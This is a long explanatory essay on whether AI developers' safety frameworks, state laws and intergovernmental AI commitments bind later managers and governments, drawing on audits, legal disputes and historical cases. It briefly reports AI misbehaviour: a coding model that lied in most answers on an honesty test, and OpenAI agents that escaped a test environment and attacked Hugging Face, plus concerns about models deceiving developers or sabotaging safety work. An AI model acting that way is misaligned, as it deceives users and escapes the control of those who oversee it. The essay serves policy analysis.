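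These scores measure only the written frameworks, so a company would score badly if its framework was vague, even if its private safeguards were excellent, and would score well if it had an excellent framework but ignored it. Stelling did this work while at SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. The paper discloses this and gives the reasoning behind every score so that readers can check it.

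The revision also shows that two frameworks became weaker. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils that oversaw its framework with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". It also removed the figure it had given as an example of dangerous acceleration, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Stelling and colleagues found no clear explanation for these changes, but note that the companies' internal practices may not have changed. Anthropic, by contrast, explained its retreat from the pause commitment at length.

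Vaguer wording makes a promise safer for the company that made it. If a developer says that progress twice as fast as before is dangerous, outsiders can ask whether it has reached that point, but they have much less to judge by if it says only that progress must be "substantially" faster. Concern for reputation can therefore lead a company to promise less, unless audits also penalise vagueness, as this one does.

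### Whether anyone paid for retreating

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers both what companies have written and what they have done. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

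The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Yet Anthropic kept the overall grade of C+ it had received in the previous edition, before it dropped its pause commitment, and it got the highest grade for its safety framework.

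This is partly because a single commitment has little effect on a grade based on 37 indicators. The experts also graded against fixed standards, so Anthropic did not get its C+ merely for being better than its rivals. But customers and recruits usually choose among existing companies, so if all the leading developers retreat from their commitments together, the one that retreats least can keep its reputation as the most careful.

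The index also has limits. The experts relied heavily on what companies chose to disclose, which they could not verify independently, and they decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. Its safety framework grades also drew on SaferAI's indicators and evidence, so they are not fully independent confirmation of Stelling and colleagues' findings. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights, whose customers can add their own safety controls.

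Some evidence suggests that companies care how they look. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies. He also said that most of them had shown little interest in taking part at first. Five of the nine responded this time. But Tegmark has an incentive to say that the survey works, and xAI, which had responded to earlier surveys, did not respond to this one.

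### xAI's honesty threshold and Google's Deep Think

Individual releases can show more directly what happens when a commitment gets in the way of a product. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases recorded by the Midas Project, which tracks companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them.

In August 2025, xAI published a framework with an unusually clear rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher argues that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it can act by itself, as coding models often do. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49% of the time, just below the limit.

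If the framework made no exception for coding models, xAI broke the rule within days with the first release, while the people who had written the rule were still in charge. The second release is harder to interpret, because xAI may have made the later model slightly more honest to comply, or the result may have fallen below 50% by chance. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework included specific thresholds for hacking ability, and that xAI removed them from the final version after releasing Grok 4, which exceeded them.

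Google's case is about what outsiders could see. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run additional tests of its own before the release and found no safety reason to hold it back.

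Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later, with separate safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had probably been running on this newer model, and that people had used it for seven days while Google pointed to tests of the previous model. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. The passage she quotes also requires Google to evaluate the model, but not to publish the results at once. If Google did the tests, it may have kept its commitment without anyone outside the company being able to confirm it.

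Gallagher also lists OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI and its critics disagree about what the company's safety framework required. She notes that no independent body can settle such disputes before a model ships. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that outside checks on compliance with safety frameworks remain limited, partly because standardised external audits do not exist. When a company and its critics each have a plausible reading of a framework, most customers will not study the documents to find out who is right, so the company's reputation may hardly suffer.

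### Retreats under the same leaders

None of these audits can show that a change of leadership caused a company to break a promise. The clearest retreats happened with no change of leadership. Musk ran xAI both when it published its honesty threshold and when it released Grok Code Fast 1. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had the same chief executives when they weakened their pause pledges as when they made them. Competition and commercial pressure are more likely explanations than new leaders feeling free of their predecessors' promises.

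This doesn't mean that new leaders are just as reliable. These companies have changed leaders too rarely for anyone to compare the two groups. Inflection comes closest to a test, because it scored low in Wang and colleagues' audit after most of its staff had left for Microsoft. But nobody had scored it before they left, so it may have been doing just as badly then.

A better test would score companies before and after a change of leader and compare them with similar companies that kept the same leader. Nvidia's scores from before Huang resigned could serve as a starting point. If Nvidia does worse under Kress, researchers would still have to rule out other causes, such as new competition, a change in the law or a change in what the company publishes.

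### Being seen to comply

Reputation gives a later actor a reason to appear to keep a promise, which is often not the same as a reason to keep it. Kress could hire an auditor who asks few questions. Nvidia could then announce that it had an auditor, and most outsiders could not tell a lenient audit from a demanding one. Stelling and colleagues admit that their method would miss this, because it can give a company credit for promising outside audits even if the company then chooses auditors with too little expertise or independence.

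People who plan far ahead may also break a commitment if they can conceal it. The owner in the earlier example has 10 to lose, but she will still break the commitment if the chance of discovery is below 30%. Her reputation protects the public only if somebody is checking, so the evaluators now working inside Anthropic are more valuable than another public statement of its values. A company might also spend money on a visible safeguard when an invisible one, such as better protection of its model weights, would prevent more harm.

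Sometimes a company gains from breaking a commitment even when everyone can see the breach. If bringing a release forward gained the company 12 instead of 3, the owner would break the commitment openly and accept the loss of 10. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard their scaling policies once these became inconvenient. They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. Investors' reaction to Anthropic's six-week delay in November suggests that this is not always true, but such a short delay is a mild test. A company can also build a reputation among investors for never delaying its work to keep a promise.

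If Nvidia also has a moral duty to the public to get a competent audit, Kress has to find a competent auditor, even if a lenient one would cost less and look the same to outsiders.

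## What the law enforces against later managers of AI companies

A voluntary commitment can acquire legal force, although no court will make Kress hire a competent auditor merely because Huang signed the White House accord. A statute may require a company to do what it has published, and under older law courts may penalise a company that misled people or compensate those who relied on its word. These rules apply to the company, so they still apply when new managers take over. But the law usually enforces something narrower than what the company promised.

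### What California's statute requires

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, covers any "large frontier developer". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Because affiliates count, a large company can't avoid the law by moving its models into a small subsidiary. Nvidia, Kress's company, easily passes the revenue test, so whether the law covers it depends on how much computing power it uses to train its own models.

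Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets out the main duty. A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets danger thresholds, secures its model weights, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its models internally. The statute doesn't set the thresholds or require anyone to promise a pause.

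If the company breaks its own framework, it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it. The company is liable for the penalty, and a new chief executive can't cancel a breach that happened under her predecessor by rewriting the framework.

The statute doesn't explain how to count violations, so releasing a model without a required safeguard might be one violation or many. Gallagher thinks the maximum penalty is too low to deter anyone. She notes that Anthropic was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year in revenue in early 2026, and at that rate it would earn $1 million in less than half an hour.

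### Weakening a framework lawfully

Suppose a company's framework requires outsiders to test the safeguards on any model that could help people make biological weapons, and a new chief executive wants to remove that requirement. Under SB 53, she has to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. She doesn't need the state's permission, the new rule can be weaker than the old one, and the statute sets no standard for the justification. From then on, the company complies with the law by following the weaker rule.

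A later manager may not even have to announce a change to the company's framework before using it. The 30-day deadline for publishing a change runs from the modification, so a company could apparently change its rule on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and publish the new rule on 30 March. The Attorney General could argue that a company must comply with the framework it has published, so an unpublished change does not count yet. The text allows both readings. The Texas court in *Halliburton* was stricter with an employer that wanted to change its arbitration scheme, and Anthropic's 2023 policy promised to publish changes before they took effect. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define a "material modification", so managers may also decide that a change is too minor to announce.

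The statute does bar her from leaving out any of the ten subjects and from making materially false or misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk. If she wrote that new evidence had made the outside test unnecessary, when she had dropped it to meet a launch date, that justification could itself violate the statute.

A new chief executive would also find it hard to ignore the framework quietly. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments, including their results and the role outsiders played. Employees who work on these risks may report violations to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate. It must also give them an anonymous internal channel and must normally share their reports with its officers and directors every quarter, so she would struggle to claim that nobody had told her about a breach.

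SB 53 enforces roughly what Anthropic promised in 2023, which was to follow its rule while it was in effect and to change it openly, but the law does not enforce a promise to keep the rule.

Later managers may have other ways to avoid the duty. The statute does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, or where federal law overrides it. A chief executive could therefore free her company from part of the duty by signing a federal contract that strictly conflicts with it.

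### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires frontier developers to publish frameworks and follow them. It allows a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. But as Gallagher observes, both states let the company decide what its framework says. A manager can therefore still be better off changing an inconvenient rule than breaking it.

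The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives a later manager less freedom. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign its safety chapter agree to keep their safety frameworks at least "state-of-the-art". They must record how and why they change a framework, and send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days. A company could therefore follow this procedure and still break the code if it weakened its framework so much that it fell behind good practice elsewhere.

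The code is a way of showing compliance with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks whether or not they have signed the code. A company whose new chief executive withdrew from the code would still have that duty, and the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. "State-of-the-art" is a vague standard, though, and it might become less demanding if all the leading companies weakened their frameworks together.

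### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

SB 53 had been in force for about five weeks when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes some of the safeguards the company added against customers who might misuse the model. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, and it diverts suspicious traffic to a less capable model. The dispute is about whether OpenAI also needed safeguards in case the model itself deceived its developers or sabotaged their safety research.

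The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for any model with High cyber capability, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the framework's wording was ambiguous. OpenAI said it had meant to require the safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, although OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it.

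The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already had the highest scores in the world on tests of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity. Gallagher adds that OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but conceded on page 29 that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

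If the critics have read the framework correctly, OpenAI's sincerity would help it only partly. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement made reasonably and in good faith, but has no such excuse for failing to comply with the framework. If the safety report changed the rule rather than explaining it, OpenAI had 30 days to publish the modified framework and a justification. OpenAI would have done better to clarify the wording before the release, as the Midas Project argued. A later chief executive would have even more reason to clarify unclear wording, because she couldn't say what she had meant by a text that other people wrote.

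The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The question came up again after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts then asked whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for models it uses internally. In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments, including one on loss of control, that it had committed to publishing for its Astra models, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). Outsiders can check whether a document was published much more easily than whether a safeguard was adequate.

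Official action has centred on the Hugging Face attack. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites on its title page the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under close monitoring, while failing to follow its own internal policies.

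OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major laboratory has found, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the state's claims.

### Anthropic's two documents

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the new law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Gallagher, whose article presents the Midas Project's findings, calls the compliance framework much thinner and says it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Under this arrangement, a later chief executive who broke the Responsible Scaling Policy but followed the compliance framework would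 face no penalty under SB 53.

Anthropic may be legally required to follow its Responsible Scaling Policy, even though it named a different document as its framework under SB 53. The statute defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the policy seems to fit that definition. The Attorney General could argue that a company can't avoid the duty to comply with such a document by giving the title to another one. Anthropic could reply that SB 53 refers to a single framework and lets the company write it. Even if Anthropic is right, the statute's ban on misleading statements covers everything it says about managing catastrophic risk. A chief executive who claimed to be following the voluntary policy while ignoring it could still break the law.

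Gallagher connects the two documents with Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause, but the separate filing made little difference to that decision. Even if the voluntary policy had been Anthropic's official framework, the company could have dropped the commitment by publishing the new version and its reasons, and it did publish both. The separation matters more for breaches of a rule still in force. Anthropic only had to admit the lapse when it completed a round of tests three days late under its 2023 policy, but a similar delay under a statutory framework might lead to a penalty.

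### Misleading customers and investors

Laws against deception apply even to companies that SB 53 doesn't cover and to statements that aren't in any framework. A company deceives people if it makes a promise it doesn't intend to keep or claims to have a safeguard it lacks, but not necessarily if it makes a sincere promise and later changes its mind. Later managers are therefore most at risk of breaking these laws when they leave an old promise on the company's website after they have stopped keeping it. If Kress dismissed Nvidia's independent auditor and then told customers that the auditor still checked its models, she would be making a false statement herself. If she openly withdrew from the accord, a deception case would be much weaker.

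The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which began an inquiry into AI developers in 2026, enforces the federal ban on deceptive and unfair business practices. Its work on privacy shows that an old promise can sometimes still bind a company after it announces a change. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' personal data, then revised its policy and rented out data it had collected under the old one. When Facebook was buying WhatsApp in 2014, an FTC official wrote to both companies that WhatsApp would have to keep its privacy promises after the sale.

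Those customers had already handed over their data on the old terms. But someone who subscribes to a chatbot after its developer openly drops a safety pledge has given up nothing in return for it. A customer who paid for a year in advance because of the pledge would have a better complaint.

States have similar laws. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that the Florida Attorney General is suing OpenAI under Florida's deceptive practices act over what the company told people about ChatGPT, and has asked for a temporary order to stop its frontier work unless third parties oversee it. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that California wants a court to order OpenAI to secure its test environments, monitor its systems, and pay $2,500 per violation. At that rate, 400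 violations would equal SB 53's $1 million penalty, and California courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million under these laws for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

An injunction could bind OpenAI's later managers more firmly than the company's own framework does, because they can amend the framework themselves but would have to ask the court to change the injunction.

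Investors can sue if a company misled them about something important and they lost money when the truth came out. Anthropic, which went public in November, has made such a suit harder by describing its risks frankly. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and other groups filed against five AI developers, cites Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Investor suits protect the public only incidentally, because shareholders would have no loss to recover if the share price rose when a company abandoned a safeguard, however dangerous the decision was.

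### People who relied on a promise

Promissory estoppel is a rule of contract law that can make a promise enforceable even if the promisor received nothing in exchange. The promisor must have had reason to expect that someone would act on the promise, that person must reasonably have acted on it, and enforcing the promise must be the only way to avoid injustice. California courts also require the promise to be clear.

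In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), a political consultant gave documents to reporters who promised not to name him. Their editors overruled them and printed his name, and he lost his job the same day. The US Supreme Court held that freedom of the press did not bar his promissory estoppel claim, and Minnesota's highest court then upheld an award of $200,000. The newspapers had to pay even though the editors had promised him nothing themselves, and a chief executive who overrules her predecessor is in much the same position.

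An employee of an AI company would find it harder to win. A researcher who joined Anthropic because of its pause commitment would have to explain why she relied on a policy that the board could change. Her case would be stronger if a senior manager had personally assured her that the company would not change the policy to avoid a pause. Someone who joined OpenAI's Superalignment team because of the promised computing power could point to a definite figure, though OpenAI would say that it had pledged the computing power to the problem and not to her team.

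A court may also limit the remedy to what the person lost. If the OpenAI researcher had turned down a job that paid $50,000 a year more, and stayed for two years, she might recover $100,000. She would be very unlikely to get an order making OpenAI hand over the computers. A testing institute that had hired staff because a laboratory promised it access might also recover its costs. Members of the public who only felt safer because of a pledge have usually not acted on it, so they have no claim, even if the pledge was made for their benefit.

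### Whether legal force makes companies promise less

Gallagher fears that other developers will follow Anthropic and put as little as possible into the documents the law enforces. They have an incentive to do so, because the state can fine a company for missing a deadline. A lawyer who knows this will advise the company not to publish deadlines, and its next chief executive will inherit a framework that commits her to so little that she can hardly break it.

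But companies were weakening their promises before the law could punish them. Anthropic did so in October 2024 and xAI by August 2025, a month before California enacted SB 53. Legislators had introduced the bill in January 2025, so xAI may have anticipated it, but competition explains these changes at least as well.

The law also requires new developers, once they are large enough, to publish a framework and follow it, including those that would otherwise make no commitments. Whether this makes up for more cautious drafting by companies like Anthropic depends on how much the voluntary promises were worth, since a detailed promise that managers can drop without penalty may protect people less than a modest one they have to keep.

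Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has suggested that legislators' reluctance to prescribe standards in SB 53 may be a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to know which standards are best. Gallagher accepts that legislators probably shouldn't write technical rules, but doesn't think companies should write their own either. She also doubts that outside auditors would solve the problem, because Anthropic would probably pass an audit against a framework it had designed to be easy to pass.

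Her model is American accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, under which governments would set the results they want and license competing private bodies to decide how to achieve them. Either system would prevent a new chief executive from lowering the minimum standard by amending the company's framework. In March 2026, the White House instead recommended overriding state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks. If Congress did that, later managers would mainly face deception law and claims from the few people who could prove they had relied on a promise.

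## How far a government is bound by its predecessors

A legislature usually can't bind the ones that follow it, so Congress could override California's statute even if an earlier Congress had voted never to do so. A new legislature can also repeal the old one's laws, and a new president can revoke the last one's orders. Internationally, however, the state remains the same through every change of government, and its treaties still bind it. If the United States had promised Japan by treaty to keep safety frameworks compulsory, it would still owe Japan that promise after an election.

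A government's decision can be lawful at home and still break a treaty made by its predecessors. Suppose a country agrees by treaty to let foreign inspectors test its most powerful AI models, and a new parliament then repeals the law that made companies admit them. The companies may now lawfully turn the inspectors away, but the state has broken its treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) bars a state from using its own laws to justify such a breach. In 2020 a British minister told Parliament that a bill on trade within the United Kingdom would break international law "in a specific and limited way". Parliament had the power to pass it anyway, though the government later dropped the offending clauses.

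### The Tinoco arbitration

Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's war minister, seized power in January 1917 and ruled until August 1919. In 1922 the government that followed passed a law cancelling currency he had issued and contracts his government had made with private parties, as New Jurist's *The Cracks of Peaceful Regime Change* recounts. Britain took up the claims of the Royal Bank of Canada, which had paid money to the regime, and of a British-owned company with a concession to look for oil. The two countries asked William Howard Taft, the US chief justice and a former president, to decide. The United Nations' *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)* (1923) reprints his award.

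Costa Rica argued that Tinoco's promises had never bound the country because he had taken power illegally, and that Britain could not rely on a government it had refused to recognise. Taft rejected both arguments. He reasoned that Tinoco had in fact governed the country, and that a government can act for the state without respecting the previous constitution. Tinoco's valid commitments therefore bound Costa Rica, whoever governed next.

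Britain still lost on both claims. The bank had paid out the money as the regime was collapsing, and Taft found that the bank knew the money was for Tinoco and his brother to use abroad. According to the digest of the case in Probe International's *Odious Debts* (1988), the transactions were "full of irregularities", and Costa Rica committed no international wrong by annulling them. The oil claim failed because Tinoco's own constitution required both houses of his congress to approve the concession's tax terms, and only one had.

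A new government inherits promises even from a regime it detests, but it may refuse to keep one that a leader made for private gain or without the authority his country's laws required. If a president promised a foreign company never to inspect its AI models in return for a bribe, his successor could refuse to honour the promise.

### When a public statement binds a state

A government can also bind its successors without a treaty. In 1973, Australia and New Zealand sued France in the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France refused to take part. In 1974, its new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, and his ministers publicly announced that France would stop testing in the atmosphere after that summer. In *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974), the Court held by nine votes to six that these announcements legally bound France,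 so the Court had nothing left to decide.

Under the Court's two main conditions, the state must make its statement publicly, through someone entitled to speak for it, and must intend to be bound. According to the passage reprinted by Trans-Lex, an online collection of legal texts, "nothing in the nature of a quid pro quo" is then necessary, and no other state has to accept the undertaking or even reply. The statement may be spoken or written. Because it limits the state's freedom of action, judges should interpret it narrowly. France had not reserved a right to change its mind, and the Court refused to assume that it had kept an arbitrary power to do so. Companies, by contrast, usually reserve a right in writing to revise their safety frameworks.

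Judge Federico de Castro dissented because he thought the French statements were political and showed no intention to accept a legal duty. His doubt was reasonable, since France had never described its announcements as legally binding, and finding them binding let the Court avoid ruling on whether the tests had been lawful.

Such an obligation can be narrow. A later president, Jacques Chirac, resumed nuclear testing in the Pacific in 1995, but he kept France's 1974 promise by testing underground. New Zealand asked the Court to reopen the case, and the Court refused because its judgment had concerned tests in the atmosphere. The new tests disappointed many people who had hoped the promise covered more.

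The Court was also stricter about intention in a later case, *Frontier Dispute* (1986). Mali's head of state had told a reporter that his government would accept an African commission's ruling on its disputed border, even if the line ran through his own capital. A chamber of the Court held that this statement did not bind Mali. The two countries could have made an ordinary agreement, so the judges saw no reason to treat his interview remark as a legal promise.

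The same reasoning applies to the AI summits. The governments at Bletchley and Seoul were negotiating with one another and could have signed a treaty. They chose general phrases about cooperation, so a court would be reluctant to find that any of them had bound itself. A president who announced in a formal address that his country would never let an AI system launch a nuclear weapon would be much closer to France's position.

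### What a later legislature can undo

A British Act of 1919 set rules for compensating people whose land the state had taken, and provided that inconsistent rules would have no effect. In 1925 Parliament passed a housing law that gave owners of slum property less compensation. In *Ellen Street Estates v Minister of Health* (1934), a property company argued that the 1919 Act still protected it. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because Parliament can't control how a later Parliament legislates. This is part of parliamentary sovereignty, the doctrine that Parliament can make or repeal any law. If Britain passed an AI safety act today with a clause saying no later act could weaken it, the next Parliament could still weaken it.

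The US Congress can't make its ordinary laws permanent either, but the government may have to pay when it changes them. During the savings bank crisis of the 1980s, regulators persuaded healthy banks to take over failing ones whose debts exceeded their assets. They agreed that a buyer could count the shortfall, called "supervisory goodwill", toward its required capital. Glendale Federal, a California bank, took on a Florida bank with a shortfall of about $734 million and could write this off over 40 years. In 1989 Congress sharply restricted the practice. This left several banks with too little capital, and regulators seized some of them.

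In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. Justice David Souter reasoned in the leading opinion that the regulators had promised to bear the cost if the rules changed. Congress therefore remained free to change the rules, but the government had to pay if it did.

A government that wanted an AI commitment to outlast it could use the same method. For example, it could sign a ten-year contract with a testing institute and agree to pay compensation if a successor ended the work early. The successor could still close the programme, but the institute wouldn't bear the whole loss. This works only if the government has signed a contract, so nobody can claim *Winstar* damages when a president abandons a summit declaration.

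### Promises between governments without legal force

A political commitment is one that governments make to each other without intending it to be legally binding. Governments often prefer such commitments because they are quick to agree and don't need a legislature's approval. A later government that drops one may be behaving badly, but it isn't breaking the law.

Under the Iran nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the United States and other powers agreed to lift sanctions. The State Department told Congress that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, and that nobody had signed it. While the deal was still being negotiated, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018,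 although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. A year later, Iran began to exceed them.

Iran could not sue the United States for leaving the 2015 nuclear deal, so it sued under a treaty of friendship that the Shah's government had signed in 1955. The 1979 revolution had overthrown the Shah, but Iran was still the same state and the treaty was still in force. In October 2018 the International Court of Justice relied on the treaty to order the United States to exempt food, medicine and some other goods from its sanctions. The United States then gave the one year's notice required to end the treaty.

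However, some political commitments last. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The leaders of China, Russia and the United States reaffirmed that statement in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The commitment has outlasted the Soviet Union because successive leaders chose to repeat it. It is also easy to repeat, since it doesn't require anyone to give up a weapon.

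### Where the AI commitments stand

| Commitment | Legal form | Who can end it | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Treaty; binds states that ratify it | Each party, on about three months' notice | Britain's new government signed; the Biden administration signed but left office without ratifying |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Political commitment | Each government, for itself | Britain kept up the testing work; the United States turned away from the safety agenda without renouncing the text |
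| Seoul Declaration and Ministerial Statement (2024) | Political commitments | Each government, for itself | Most leaders changed; the next summit produced no shared thresholds |
| US executive order on AI (2023) | Binding on federal agencies while in force | Any president | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons (2024) | Political commitment | Either government | Trump and Xi reached a related oral understanding in November 2026 |
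| US–China dialogue (September 2026) | Political commitment | Either government | The leaders who agreed it remain in office; they discussed AI again in November |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Voluntary pledge by companies, which Trump also signed | Each company, for itself | The same administration remains; one signatory has left his company |

The Council of Europe's convention on AI has the firmest legal form of these commitments, but it deals least directly with the most powerful models. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. The convention requires governments to manage the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to consider whether to ban some uses. But governments have considerable freedom in how they apply it to private companies, and they may leave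 out activities that protect national security. It also contains no thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

Britain negotiated the Council of Europe's convention on AI under the Conservatives and signed it under Labour, two months after the 2024 election. A signature without ratification creates only a weak duty. By the usual rule, a state that has signed must not defeat the treaty's purpose until it has made clear that it won't join. Bill Clinton's administration signed the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, and in 2002 George W. Bush's administration ended this duty with a one-page letter saying that the United States would not join.

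### What became of the summits and the executive order

Britain and the United States, the two countries that did most to follow up the Bletchley Declaration, have since treated it differently. Britain's Labour government kept the AI Safety Institute that the Conservatives had founded and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Trump administration also kept the American institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. At the Paris summit that February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Neither country signed the Paris declaration. Refusing to sign a new declaration doesn't withdraw a country from an earlier one, but after Vance's speech other governments had little reason to count on Washington's support for the Bletchley agenda.

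Turnover was even faster among the leaders who agreed the Seoul Declaration. Within thirteen months, six of the ten countries had a new president or prime minister: Japan, Britain, the United States, Canada, Germany and South Korea. None of these changes ended the commitment, because the leaders had made it on behalf of their countries. But the ministers' plan to develop shared thresholds depended on officials continuing to work on it, and the Paris declaration had no such thresholds. A later government can let a promise to cooperate lapse by giving its officials other work.

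Biden's executive order, by contrast, imposed duties that were binding but short-lived. Among other things, it required companies to tell the government about very large training runs and to share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, and three days later he ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under it. The voluntary review of new models that he set up in June 2026 covers some of the same ground, but he adopted it as his own policy, not as an inherited one.

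### Human control of weapons

On 16 November 2024, two months before he left office, Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima. The White House reported that both leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China published a similar account. Congress strengthened the American commitment the next month by declaring in a defence act that AI should not compromise the principle that people must carry out a president's decisions to use nuclear weapons. A later president who disagreed would have to either ask Congress to repeal that policy or act against it.

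Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent's reported remarks don't mention the Lima statement, so it's unclear whether the leaders meant to reaffirm it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement isn't in any written statement from the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". That is broader than Bessent's version because it doesn't single out military decisions.

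The new understanding covers more than the old one and is harder to hold anyone to. The Lima understanding covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement as covering "any" military decision and then, in the same interview, only "major" operations. A person can also be involved in a decision without controlling it, for example by approving a machine's recommendation in a few seconds. VOA quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research organisation, who warns that commanders under pressure may come to depend on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions belong to people. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

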